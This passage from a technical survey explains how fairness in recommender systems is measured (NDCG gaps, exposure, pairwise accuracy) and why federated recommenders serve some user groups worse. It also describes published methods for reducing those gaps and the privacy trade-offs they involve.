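$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{v_r}{\log_2(r+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}\text{ of the best possible list}}.$$

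NDCG gives the first three places weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Suppose two users each like exactly two films, and each gets a list of three films that includes both. The first user finds them in places 1 and 3, which gives an NDCG of $1.5/1.63=0.92$. The second finds them in places 2 and 3 and gets $1.13/1.63=0.69$. Recall is 1 for both users. If the first user's experience is typical of men and the second's of women, the recall gap is zero and the NDCG gap is 0.23.

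The result also depends on what counts as the best possible list. *TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021), a method for balancing the interests of customers and providers, uses the original recommender's list. Every user therefore starts with an NDCG of 1, even if the original recommender served women badly. The measure can show how a later correction distributes losses in NDCG among users, but not whether the original recommender was fair.

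### Exposure

Item-side measures mostly concern exposure, the amount of attention that lists direct to an item. Wu and colleagues use the same position weights as DCG and add them up over all users whose lists contain the item. If $r_{u,i}$ is the place of item $i$ in user $u$'s list, its exposure is

$$e_i=\sum_u\frac{1}{\log_2(r_{u,i}+1)} .$$

Suppose a recruiter gets a list of three applicants with predicted suitability of 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70. The first two are men and the third is a woman. The men's average exposure is 0.82 and the woman's is 0.50, so she gets 61% of their average exposure despite having 98% of their average predicted suitability. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a similar example to show how a small difference in relevance becomes a large difference in opportunity.

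*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) gives two measures of group fairness. The first compares the groups' exposures directly, which gives a ratio of 0.61 here. The second divides each group's exposure by its average relevance before comparing them, which gives 0.63. A ratio of 1 is fair under both measures. No ordering of three applicants achieves that, so auditors usually add up exposure over many lists. If three recruiters see the same applicants in rotated order, each applicant gets a total exposure of 2.13.

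A provider with many items naturally gets more exposure, so Wu and colleagues divide a provider's total exposure by the number of its items or by their total predicted ratings. But if the model underrates women's suitability, dividing by predicted ratings makes their low exposure look deserved.

### Comparing pairs of items

*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google, 2019) proposes a fairness measure that takes users' preferences into account without estimating relevance for every item. It defines pairwise accuracy as the probability that an item a user clicked ranks above another relevant item that the user did not click. Pairwise fairness requires this probability to be the same for clicked items from each group, among clicks that led to the same amount of later engagement, such as viewing time.

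Overall pairwise accuracy can hide a bias, so they also calculate it separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups. Their example has three items from group $A$ and three from group $B$:

| List, from top to bottom | Clicked item | Ranked above, of all others | Of the same group | Of the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_2,A_3,B_1,A_1,B_2,B_3$ | $A_1$ | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
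| $A_1,A_2,A_3,B_1,B_2,B_3$ | $B_1$ | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Both lists have the same overall accuracy, but in the second the user wanted an item from group $B$ and the system ranked every item from group $A$ above it. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) expresses the corresponding gap as the accuracy for $A$ items against $B$ items minus the accuracy for $B$ items against $A$ items.

People click high-ranked items partly because of their position. To remove this effect, Beutel and colleagues picked two relevant items at random for a small share of requests and showed them in random order in the second and third places. They used the measure to compare a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of items, with the other items in a large recommender in use at Google. Overall, accuracy was 8.3% higher for the other items than for the subgroup, and in comparisons across groups it was 35.6% higher.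 Adding a penalty during training reduced the 35.6% gap to 2.6%.

They also prove that equal mean squared error and calibration don't guarantee fair rankings. Suppose users click 60% of the items in one group and 40% in the other, and the model predicts 0.6 for every item in the first group and 0.4 for every item in the second. The model is calibrated, and the mean squared error is 0.24 in both groups. Yet every item in the first group ranks above every item in the second, regardless of which items a user would click. A federation whose rating predictions have equal error across groups therefore still has to check whether its ranked lists are fair.

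Pairwise accuracy covers only items that an earlier stage of the system has selected as candidates, so it does not measure whether that stage leaves out a group's items.

### Recommendations that don't depend on the sensitive attribute

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, ask whether a user would have received the same recommendations with a different gender, race or age. Let $Z$ be the user's sensitive attribute, $X$ the features that it doesn't influence, and $L_z$ the list that the user would get if $Z$ were $z$. The recommender is counterfactually fair if, for every user, every possible list $\ell$ and every other value $z'$,

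$$P(L_{z'}=\ell\mid Z=z,\,X=x)=P(L_z=\ell\mid Z=z,\,X=x).$$

Users may differ in which attributes they want fairness to cover. Leaving gender out of the input doesn't achieve fairness, because a person's viewing history can reveal gender.

Li and colleagues consider this definition more reasonable than equal rates. In their example, an admission decision should stay the same if only the student's gender changed, but women and men may be admitted at different rates because they prefer different subjects. The example works only if gender doesn't influence those preferences. If it does, the preferences don't belong in $X$, and the definition requires the system to ignore them. Their method goes further by making the numbers that represent a user independent of the sensitive attribute. Lists computed from those numbers then have the same distribution in every group. This is demographic parity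 for whole lists, and like equal rates, it doesn't allow for differences in taste between groups.

### Where the definitions conflict

Equal quality and independence can conflict, as on a hypothetical job site that shows one job to each of ten women and ten men. Going by past applications, eight women want care jobs and two want engineering jobs, and for men the numbers are reversed.

| What the site shows | Useful to women | Useful to men | Women shown engineering | Men shown engineering |
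|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care jobs to women, engineering jobs to men | 80% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Engineering jobs to everyone | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Each person's preferred type | 100% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Either type, by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Showing jobs purely by gender gives both groups equal quality, so comparing their NDCG or recall would not reveal the stereotyping. Showing everyone engineering jobs makes recommendations independent of gender but serves women much worse. Choosing jobs by coin toss achieves both equal quality and independence from gender, but makes the site half as useful as it could be.

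Past applications may reflect discrimination, even though following each person's preference looks best here. User ratings can also favor stereotypes. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) describes a study in which people rated image search results higher when they matched occupational stereotypes. Evaluating job recommendations therefore requires looking at both the quality gap and the share of each type of job that each group sees.

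Fairness to users can also reduce fairness to providers. Suppose a music service shows every listener the same two songs, one from a large label and one from a small label, and chooses only their order. All ten women prefer the large label's song, and the ten men are evenly split. Putting each listener's favourite first would serve women and men equally well, but it would give the large label 15 of the 20 first places. To give both labels equal exposure, the service puts the small label's song first for five of the women, so the women get worse rankings than the men.

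| | Women's NDCG | Men's NDCG | Large label's exposure | Small label's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 0.82 | 1 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Every favourite first | 1 | 1 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

Closing the gap between women and men reduces the small label's exposure by 11%. If exposure should instead be proportional to relevance, the same change makes the service fairer to providers, because the large label's song has three times as many fans and received too little exposure when the two were equal.

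Wu and colleagues argue that fairer exposure cannot improve fairness between customers. This follows because they score every customer's original list as 1, so any change can only introduce differences. If NDCG were based on what users actually like, a correction for providers could also narrow a gap between users, for example if women had been missing songs they would have liked from small labels.

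Exposure and pairwise accuracy can also give different results. Before Beutel and colleagues changed the Google recommender, it ranked the subgroup's items above others about as often as users preferred them, so by that standard exposure was in line with demand. But users who wanted an item from the subgroup were much less likely to find it ranked first.

### How the measures break down

*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) cites a count of more than 30 fairness measures for recommenders, some of which researchers proposed without analysing their limits. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, analysed many of them and found that some scores were impossible for any system to reach, some were always perfect and some could not be computed.

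Small systems clearly show the problems with some fairness measures. If ten users get three recommendations each from a catalogue of 100 items, there are only 30 places. Coverage, the share of items that appear in at least one list, can't exceed 0.3, so even the fairest possible system appears unfair. Another measure counts the items that get at least their guaranteed share of places, which is 30 divided by 100, rounded down to zero. Every item meets that threshold, so the score is perfect whatever the system recommends. The entropy of exposure is undefined if any item is never recommended, because it uses the logarithm of each item's share of places. Rampisela corrects the formulas for coverage and entropy but considers the guaranteed-share measure impossible to repair.

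Fairness between groups can hide large differences within them. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) used language models as recommenders and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same quality and approaches 1 when a few people get all of it. With the most accurate model on film data, the index was 0.13 between twelve groups defined by combinations of gender, age and occupation, but 0.71 between individuals. Much of the individual inequality probably comes from the difficulty of the task, since 62% of users got no relevant film among their ten recommendations. The group results are uncertain because the smallest group had only two people.

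Two measures of spread can rank the same systems in opposite orders. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro et al., 2026) compares seven recommenders. On a video dataset, the least accurate one, with an average NDCG of 0.009, had the lowest standard deviation across users (0.054) and the highest Gini index (0.973), so it was the fairest of the seven by standard deviation and the least fair by Gini index. When nearly everyone gets useless recommendations, the scores differ little in absolute terms but a lot relative to their average. Reports of a spread or gap in NDCG should therefore include the average.

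Researchers have also tried to combine fairness and relevance in one score. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) computes the best item-side fairness possible at each level of relevance, then measures how far a system is from a chosen point on that frontier. Across six datasets, existing combined measures did not agree consistently with this distance. Disagreement was greater on larger datasets and for relevance measures that depend on position, such as NDCG. This shows the older measures are unreliable only if one accepts the distance as the right standard, and the distance depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to fairness.

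### What each measure needs in a federation

When every client is one person's phone, no client can compare women with men, but many of these measures need only sums:

| Measure | What each client sends |
|---|---|
| Gap in average NDCG or recall | For its user group: the sum of its users' scores and the number of users |
| Parity of predicted ratings | For its user group: the sum of predictions and their number |
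| Yao and Huang's four measures | For each item and user group: the sum of errors and the number of ratings |
| Exposure of item groups | For each item group: the sum of position weights |
| Coverage or Gini index of items | For each item: the number of appearances or the sum of position weights |
| Pairwise accuracy | For each combination of item groups: the number of pairs and the number in the right order |

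A phone can calculate its owner's NDCG by comparing the recommended list with items that the owner chose later or that the phone held back from training. NDCG lies between 0 and 1, so Juarez and Korolova's private reporting mechanism applies without the clipping that squared errors would need.

Measuring value unfairness requires clients to send much more data. The server has to add up the errors for each item before taking absolute values, because averaging individual clients' gaps gives the wrong result. With the 1,006 films in Yao and Huang's test and two genders, each phone would send 4,024 numbers, nearly all of them zero. A phone can't leave out the zeros without revealing which films its owner rated. Noise added for privacy would also overwhelm the sums for rarely rated films.

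Exposure is easier to measure in one respect, because the sensitive attribute belongs to the items or their providers. The server can publish each item's group, so users don't have to reveal their own. Dividing exposure by relevance also requires summing the predicted relevance of the items in each group.

A phone can also do the pairwise comparisons, since both items appear in the same user's list. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that pairwise accuracy needs group and preference data only for the sampled items, while exposure measures in their original form need the complete ranking. If the clients are shops with separate catalogues, however, a pair may contain items from different shops. Neither shop can then compare them alone, so the shops would have to exchange scores or let the user's device rank both catalogues.

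It is harder to verify that recommendations are independent of the sensitive attribute. Clients can count how often each item appears in women's and men's lists, and unequal rates prove dependence. But even when the rates are equal, the groups may receive different combinations of items or see them in different positions.

Measures that compare pairs of users cannot be computed from each client's sums alone. One example is envy, the extra benefit that a user would get from another user's list. Even with pooled data, Rampisela and colleagues needed more than half an hour to compute it for each recommender on a film dataset with 2,178 test users. On phones, users' lists would also have to be sent to other users. Computing the frontier of fairness and relevance requires the full record of which users chose which items, which the server in a federation never sees.

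## Why federated recommenders serve some user groups worse

Most research on federated recommenders concerns collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings or clicks of many people, as Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*. A standard model for this is matrix factorisation, which predicts a rating from the user vector $p_i$ and the item vector $q_j$. Without the allowances for generous raters and popular items, the prediction is

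$$\hat r_{ij}=p_i\cdot q_j .$$

### One round of training

In the federated version, the user vector $p_i$ never leaves the user's phone, and the server holds only the item vectors. Kaur, Gujar and Jain (2024), in *Towards Fairness in Provably Communication-Efficient Federated Recommender Systems*, describe a system called FedRec, which trains in rounds:

1. The server picks some phones and sends them the item vectors.
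2. Each phone calculates its prediction error $e_{ij}=\hat r_{ij}-r_{ij}$ for every item its owner has rated.
3. The phone uses these errors to improve its private user vector, which it keeps.
4. For each rated item, the phone sends the server the gradient $e_{ij}p_i$, which shows how the item vector should change to fit this user better. (The full formula adds a small term that stops the numbers from growing.)
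5. The server averages the gradients it receives for each item, moves the item vector a small step in the opposite direction, and starts the next round.

Suppose a user's vector is $(1,2)$ and a film's vector is $(1,1)$, so the predicted rating is 3. The true rating is 5, so the error is $-2$, and the phone sends the gradient $(-2,-4)$, which is the error times the user's vector. If nobody else rated the film, a step size of 0.1 moves the film's vector to $(1.2,1.4)$, and the prediction rises to 4.

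If a phone sent gradients only for the items its owner had rated, its message would reveal which items those were. FedRec therefore has each phone also choose some unrated items and send gradients for invented ratings of them. Other systems let each phone train for several passes and send back its own copy of the item vectors, as in FedAvg.

### When a client is one person

Local group fairness has no content on a phone with one owner, so the whole gap between women and men lies between clients. A phone cannot work out that gap alone. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Federated Matrix Factorization*, write it as

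$$\left|\frac1{|G_0|}\sum_{i\in G_0}F_i-\frac1{|G_1|}\sum_{i\in G_1}F_i\right| ,$$

where $F_i$ is the quality of user $i$'s recommendations and $G_0$ and $G_1$ are the groups. A phone knows one $F_i$. To know whether its owner's group is ahead or behind, it needs both averages, which depend on everybody else's phones and change as the model trains.

Many methods for fair classification can't be used when each client holds only one person's data. Kaur and colleagues point out that in those methods a client can hold data from many people. Training a fair model at each client, or correcting each client's predictions separately, requires each client to have data from both women and men.

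Client fairness still applies when each client is one person's phone, but it then requires equally good recommendations for every individual. Meeting that requirement would also close every gap between groups, though it is much harder than achieving group fairness because some people's tastes are more predictable than others'.

The clients can also be whole platforms, such as two film services with different catalogues. Mi and colleagues classify this as cross-domain recommendation. Each service can then compare its own women and men, so the distinction between local and global fairness applies again. As with the two hospitals, a global gap can arise even if neither service treats women and men differently, for instance because a larger share of women than men use the worse service. The designers also have to decide whether the global average counts people or accounts, because a person with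 accounts at both services appears at two clients. This question mostly doesn't arise when the clients are phones.

### Causes that pooled data would share

Several causes of group gaps have little to do with where the data is stored. *Privacy-Preserving Orthogonal Aggregation for Guaranteeing Gender Fairness in Federated Recommendation* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a basic federated recommender served men better than women on MovieLens. The dataset had fewer women than men and fewer total ratings from women, and the items each gender liked best differed by up to nearly 50%.

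Groups whose members have rated fewer items tend to get less accurate predictions, because only a person's own ratings can determine their user vector. Suppose the item vectors are already accurate and normally distributed, and a user vector has 10 numbers. If the system fits it to $n$ ratings by least squares, the extra squared error on new items averages $10/(n-11)$ times the variance of the noise in the ratings. That is 26% of the variance for someone with 50 ratings and 5% for someone with 200. Real systems reduce this error by penalising large numbers in the vector, but the penalty makes a person with few ratings look like someone with weak preferences.

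The length of users' histories can vary with their social circumstances. In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026) studied the movements of 53,253 phones in a European capital, dividing the phones into three tiers by age, price and speed. The average trajectory had 155 recorded points for high-tier phones and 99 for low-tier ones. Owners of low-tier phones were slightly more likely to live in deprived areas. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of deprivation for the low and high tiers was 0.03.

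**Fewer users.** A model that is too small to capture everyone's tastes tends to leave out the minority's first. Suppose a model has room for only one number per user. Among 100 users, the 80 men differ in how much they like action films, and the 20 women differ just as much in how much they like musicals. Neither group cares about the other's genre. The model fits the ratings best by using its one number for taste in action films, which explains 80% of the variation. The men then get personal recommendations and the women don't. With two numbers per user, the model could serve both groups. The one-number model would give the same result if the server held all the ratings in one place.

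If a group's favourites are mostly niche items, a federated recommender has weaker information about the items it should recommend to that group, because items that few people rate get few updates. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) finds that, in ordinary recommenders, the expected update to an item's vector grows in proportion to the item's popularity. A popular item's large and varied audience pulls its vector steadily towards the average user, while a small and specific group pulls a niche item's vector. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) reports the same imbalance in federated systems, where popular items' vectors change more and for longer.

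### What the averaging changes

Federation can weaken or strengthen that last cause, depending on how the server averages updates. In the example below, 6,000 phones all participate, 2,000 of their users have rated a popular film, and 20 have rated a niche film. Each rater's phone sends an update of size 1 in the same direction. The table shows how far the server moves each film's vector, before it applies the step size.

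| How the server averages | Popular film | Niche film |
|---|---|---|
| Over all phones | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| Over phones that rated the film | 1 | 1 |
| Over phones that sent a real or invented rating | 0.94 | 0.09 |

Liu and colleagues average over all phones, which preserves the ratio of 100 to 1 that pooled training has when it takes one step per rating. FedRec averages item by item, which would remove the imbalance if phones sent only real ratings, although the niche film's vector would still depend on only 20 people's ratings. Invented ratings bring much of the imbalance back. The last row assumes that each person has rated 100 of 3,000 films and invents ratings for 100 others. FedRec eventually uses the model's own predictions as the invented ratings, so their error is zero and they only dilute the average. About 206 phones invent a rating for the niche film, ten times the number of real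 raters. So a measure that protects people's privacy can slow training most for a minority's favourite items.

The server usually picks only some of the phones for each training round. If it picks a tenth of them at random and only 20 people rated a niche film, about 12% of rounds will include none of those people.

The weight given to each user matters too. *Beyond Personalization* (2025) distinguishes FedAvg's weights, proportional to each user's number of records, from the equal weights of FCF, an early federated recommender. If 4,000 men have 180 ratings each and 2,000 women have 120 each, women get 25% of the total weight under FedAvg and 33% under equal weights. Equal weights remove the effect of women's shorter histories on the item vectors, but not the effect of there being fewer women.

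Liu and colleagues compared average losses between groups defined by activity, gender or age, using film ratings and Amazon film purchases. The gaps were much smaller in their federated models than in the centralised version. Equal weights may be the reason, but this is uncertain because the centralised model also trained user by user. The federated recommendations were also less accurate, and a gap can shrink simply because the better-served group loses quality.

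Averaging also creates a mismatch between user and item vectors that pooled training doesn't have. Suppose each vector is a single number. A woman's phone has trained her private number to 2 and its copy of a film's number to 2, so their product matches her true rating of 4. Other phones have lower values for the film, so the server's average is 1.5 and her predicted rating drops to 3. Her phone can correct this by raising her private number to 2.67, but that changes her predictions for every other film. *Beyond Personalization* proves that such distortions accumulate over rounds and leave the user vector at a suboptimal point. The distortions should be largest for people whose tastes differ most from the average, so a minority group with distinctive tastes is particularly at risk.

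*Beyond Similarity* (2024) gives experimental evidence that averaging can harm recommendations, though the evidence is not about user groups. The experiments used two sets of film ratings and averaged the vectors of 10 to 100 similar clients. With more clients, accuracy rose on the training data and generally fell on the test data. According to the paper, this is because averaging strengthens the vectors of items a client has interacted with and damages the vectors of other items, which are the ones a recommender mostly has to choose from.

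### Phones that the server leaves out

A centralised recommender can train on every rating it has recorded, whatever phone the user owns, but a federated one learns only from phones that finish their work. Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, explain that working systems often choose more phones than they need, use the results from the fastest and discard the rest. They warn that memory and connection speed may correlate with income or other social differences.

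Keeping only the first replies can exclude slow phones almost entirely. Suppose 20% of phones are slow, and the server chooses 130 phones and keeps the first 100 replies. On average, 104 of the 130 are fast, so slow phones provide only about 0.5% of the updates. If 30% of one group and 10% of an equally large group have slow phones, the first group's share of the updates falls from 50% to about 44%. The harm to that group's slow-phone owners is greater than this change suggests, because the training data includes almost nobody like them. Their phones can still fit private user vectors if they download the item vectors, but other people's tastes will have shaped those item vectors.

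Slow phones can hold a lot of data. Nguyen, Huba and colleagues at Meta developed asynchronous training, in which the server uses each update when it arrives. This made predictions on data from slower devices 47% more accurate than with ordinary rounds. In a related test, the Meta team trained a language model using a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Waiting for every chosen phone took 131 hours. Choosing 30% more phones than the team needed and dropping the slowest cut this to 19 hours, but the slowest phones often held the most text. For the phones with the most data, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 73 instead of 48. Asynchronous training took 18 hours and reached 39. The phones could train only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, a rule that would often exclude people who rely on mobile data.

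*Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning* (Maeng, Lu and colleagues, RecSys 2022) examined the link between users' devices and their data. Earlier simulations had generally treated differences between devices and differences between users' data as unrelated. Modelling the two together made the effect on fairness up to 15.8 to 41 times as large. This ratio compares simulations, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be in a working system. But a test that assigns slow phones to users at random can greatly understate the harm of dropping those phones.

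The newer study by Zanella and colleagues tested exclusion on a continuous target, the coordinates of the place a phone will visit next. Predicting these is close to recommending places. Three clients, each holding many phones' records, trained the model together. Leaving out all low-tier phones hardly changed the average error, which went from 737.3 to 737.7 metres, but it increased unfairness by 16%. They measured unfairness as the share of the variation in ranked errors that device tier explains.

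The centralised model, trained on pooled data, had the lowest median error, 274 metres compared with 308 for the federated baseline, but was 7% less fair by the same measure. Differences in the records therefore seem to account for much of the gap between tiers, and excluding phones adds to it. Because the clients were large groups of phones, the study doesn't show what happens when individual phones drop out of each round.

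Some phones cannot take part because the model is too big. *Heterogeneous federated collaborative filtering using FAIR* (2023) notes that tables of item vectors often exceed the memory of most users' devices. A table for 10 million items with 64 numbers each takes 2.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Designers may respond by deliberately choosing well-equipped phones. According to *A Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Participant Selection Method for Federated Recommendation Systems* (2025), this can worsen the imbalance in the data.

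*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop that can start when a system undervalues or excludes clients with rare data. The model then serves people like them worse, and people already underrepresented in the data fall further behind. In a recommender, users who get poor lists may also rate fewer items and leave, which would give their group shorter histories and fewer members. Centralised systems also lose data when users leave, but federated systems can also lose data from users whose phones are too slow to take part in training.

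## Reducing group gaps in federated recommenders

A phone that holds one person's ratings can help close a gap in recommendation quality between women and men only if it is told whether its owner's group gets better or worse recommendations. Published methods get this information from noisy reports by every phone or from labelled data on the server. One method doesn't need it because it trains separate item vectors for each group. Most of the tests use film ratings from MovieLens, in versions with 100,000 ratings (ML-100K) and one million (ML-1M).

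### Scaling each phone's update

Liu and colleagues built their method, F2MF, on federated matrix factorisation. They add the gap between two groups' average performance, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the prediction loss. A user's performance is the negative of that user's own training loss, because NDCG and recall change in jumps and have no useful gradient. With this choice, the penalty's gradient for a user is a multiple of the gradient that the phone computes anyway, so fairness costs the phone one extra multiplication:

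1. The server sends the model and each group's average performance from the previous round, $A$ and $B$.
2. The phone computes its ordinary gradient. It multiplies the gradient by $1+\lambda$ if its owner's group is behind and by $1-\lambda$ if the group is ahead.
3. The phone sends the scaled gradient and four further numbers, a performance total and a head count for each group. For the owner's group these are the owner's performance and 1, and for the other group they are 0 and 0. The phone adds random noise to all four.
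4. The server averages the gradients with equal weights, adds up the four numbers across phones, and divides totals by counts to get the next $A$ and $B$.

In the earlier example, the true rating was 5 and one update raised the predicted rating from 3 to 4. With $\lambda=0.5$, the prediction would rise to 4.5 for a user whose group is behind and only to 3.5 for a user whose group is ahead.

The multiplier depends on which group is ahead but not on how far ahead it is. Liu and colleagues also considered penalising the squared gap, which shrinks the correction as the gap closes, but this usually had little effect when the gap was small. With the unsquared gap, two nearly level groups keep swapping places, and their multipliers swap too. Above some value of $\lambda$, the swaps became frequent and training became unstable.

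F2MF's derivation also leaves out group sizes. If the objective is the average loss over users plus $\lambda$ times the gap, the exact multiplier is $1+\lambda/s$ for the group with the higher loss and $1-\lambda/s$ for the other, where $s$ is each group's share of the users. Women are 28% of the users in ML-1M, so if they have the higher loss and $\lambda=0.5$, the exact multipliers are 2.8 for women and 0.3 for men. F2MF uses 1.5 and 0.5, which is a weaker correction for women.

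The tests grouped ML-1M users by gender, by five age bands, or by activity (the most active 20% against the rest), and grouped users in Amazon film purchase data by activity. In the plotted results, raising $\lambda$ up to the threshold brought the gap in training loss close to zero for the activity groupings. But the federated models had small gaps even with $\lambda=0$, which left little to correct, and for the five age bands the gap changed by less than 10%. Closing the gap in loss did not always close the gap in the quality of the recommended lists. When Liu and colleagues grouped users by activity, the two groups' recall moved closer for lists of one and ten items, but their scores on some other measures moved apart.

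F2MF protects only the user's group membership. Liu and colleagues treat ratings as jointly owned by the user and the service, and leave the protection of gradients to other tools.

### How much noise hides a person's group

The noise in step 3 has two parts. Each phone draws one set of random numbers at the start and keeps it, because the server could average away noise that changed every round. The phone also adds fresh noise to the two performance totals each round. Without it, only one total would change during training, which would reveal the user's group to the server.

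Liu and colleagues derive two limits on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise, which must be large enough that the server can't guess a person's group much better than by chance, and small enough that the totals stay accurate. If the server may guess right at most 60% of the time, $\sigma$ must be at least 2.8. For an average close to 1 to have at most a 1% chance of an error above 1%, $\sigma$ must be below 0.08 with the 6,022 users in their data. Meeting both limits takes at least about 7.8 million users. They simulated a large enough system by letting each user in the data stand for 10,000 people, each with noise of $\sigma=1$. Even then, a server that picks the group with the larger reported count would be right 76% of the time.

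Ding and colleagues used this to attack the smaller system. They infer a user's gender when a reported count is more than $3\sigma$ above 0 or more than $3\sigma$ below 1, since noise almost never shifts a count that far.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Users the rule names, of 6,022 | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 6,022 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 6,020 | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 474 | 96.6% |
| 1.0 | 286 | 94.4% |

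The attack shows that, on this dataset, noise small enough to keep the totals accurate hides almost no one. A system with tens of millions of users could add more noise, but a server that collects reports over a long period could use a different attack. It can average a user's early reports and late reports separately, which mostly cancels the fresh noise, then subtract one average from the other, which cancels the permanent noise. This leaves the change in the user's performance, which appears in only one of the two totals.

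As with private approval counts, the noise distorts small groups' totals most. With ML-1M's 6,040 users and $\sigma=1$, the noise in every group's count has a standard deviation of 78 people, which is 2% of the 4,331 men and 37% of the 212 users under 18. Because part of the noise is permanent, the error doesn't average out over the rounds. If the error makes the under-18s look well served when they are not, their phones may shrink their updates throughout training.

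Secure aggregation would avoid most of this, because the server needs only the sums of the four numbers. El Bacha and colleagues already protect counts by gender and label this way. F2MF could keep its multiplier and replace the noisy reports with exact reports that are masked, although a total can still reveal information about a member of a very small group.

### A graph network with the same penalty

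A graph neural network treats users and items as points and each rating as a line between them. It updates each point's vector by averaging in its neighbours' vectors, with learned weights. A user's vector then reflects the films they rated and, unlike in matrix factorisation, the ratings of other people who rated those films.

Agrawal, Sirohi and colleagues (2023), in *No prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation*, combined such a network with the scaling rule of F2MF. Their method, F²PGNN, has to tell a phone about its owner's neighbours without showing the server who rated what:

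1. Each phone encrypts the identifiers of the items its owner has rated and uploads them with the user's vector.
2. The server matches equal encrypted identifiers and sends each phone the anonymous vectors of people who rated the same items.
3. The phone trains the network on this small graph and scales the gradient by $1+\beta$ or $1-\beta$, as in F2MF.
4. It clips the scaled gradient to a maximum length, adds noise, updates its copy of the model and uploads the result with the noisy group totals.

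The matching in step 2 works only if the same film always produces the same encrypted identifier. The phones encrypt with a public key that the server distributes, so the server could encrypt the whole catalogue, compare the results with the uploads and work out every user's history. The encryption therefore protects users only if the server doesn't do this.

F²PGNN predicts ratings using a squared-error loss, so it is one of the few federated group-fairness methods tested on a numeric target. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in rating points and the gap between the groups' average losses.

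| Data and groups | F2MF, $\beta=0$ | F2MF, $\beta=0.9$ | F²PGNN, $\beta=0$ | F²PGNN, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M, gender | 1.243; 0.244 | 1.224; 0.240 | 1.212; 0.042 | 1.183; 0.037 |
| ML-1M, activity | 1.266; 0.880 | 1.177; 0.791 | 1.193; 0.072 | 1.164; 0.038 |
| ML-100K, gender | 1.580; 0.124 | 1.512; 0.121 | 1.244; 0.054 | 1.276; 0.049 |
| Amazon films, activity | 1.097; 2.544 | 1.091; 2.516 | 1.189; 0.016 | 1.179; 0.005 |

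Agrawal and colleagues report that F²PGNN reduces unfairness by 47% to 99% compared with F2MF. Most of that reduction comes from the network, not the fairness penalty. On ML-1M, the gender gap was already 83% smaller than F2MF's without the penalty ($\beta=0$), and adding the penalty removed 13% of the remaining gap. The penalty did more for the activity gap, halving what remained on ML-1M and cutting it by two thirds on the Amazon data. Raising $\beta$ usually also lowered the overall error slightly, though not for gender on ML-100K.

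The errors are also large. Ratings in ML-1M have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so predicting the average rating for everyone would give an RMSE of about 1.1. The federated matrix factorisation that Kaur and colleagues tested on the same dataset, with a different split, reached about 0.9. A model that has learned little about anyone's taste will tend to have a small gap between women and men, so the small gaps in the table are weak evidence that a good recommender could also have small gaps.

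Clipping in step 4 can also undo half of the correction. Suppose the maximum length is 0.2 and two users, one from each group, both have gradients of length 0.3. Without the penalty, clipping shortens both to 0.2. With $\beta=0.5$, the gradient from the worse-served group grows to 0.45, but clipping still shortens it to 0.2. The other gradient shrinks to 0.15. The correction then works only by slowing the better-served group. Scaling after clipping would avoid this, but the noise would have to grow with the largest possible multiplier.

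In their tests, clipping and noise raised the overall RMSE by at most 1.9% on ML-100K and by less than 0.5% on the two larger datasets. An average can hide a larger loss for people who like rarely rated items. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 6,000 phones rated a popular film and 20 rated a niche one. If every phone adds noise the size of one user's update to every film's vector, the noise in each sum is about 77 times the size of one update. That is small compared with the popular film's total of 2,000 updates, but about four times the niche film's total of 20.

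### Fair item vectors from a few labelled users

Kaur and colleagues avoid asking the phones in training for any sensitive attribute. They assume that the server already holds ratings and attributes for some people who don't take part, for example from an old public dataset. Each round of their system, RS-FairFRS, goes as follows:

1. A random 35% of phones send gradients for the item vectors, and the server averages them into shared vectors $V$.
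2. The server trains a copy of $V$ on its own labelled data, with a penalty on the difference between two groups' average squared errors. This gives fair vectors $V_{\text{fair}}$.
3. The server sends both sets to the phones. Each phone trains on its owner's ratings plus a penalty $\eta\,\lVert V_{\text{fair}}-V\rVert^2$, which keeps its item vectors close to the fair ones.

Without step 3, each phone would train only on its own ratings and pull the item vectors away from the fair solution again. The phones neither receive nor send information about groups.

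Before any correction, the federated recommender had these errors (RMSE in rating points):

| | Women | Men | Under 18 | 18 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 0.919 | 0.891 | 1.008 | 0.895 |
| ML-100K | 0.935 | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.957 |

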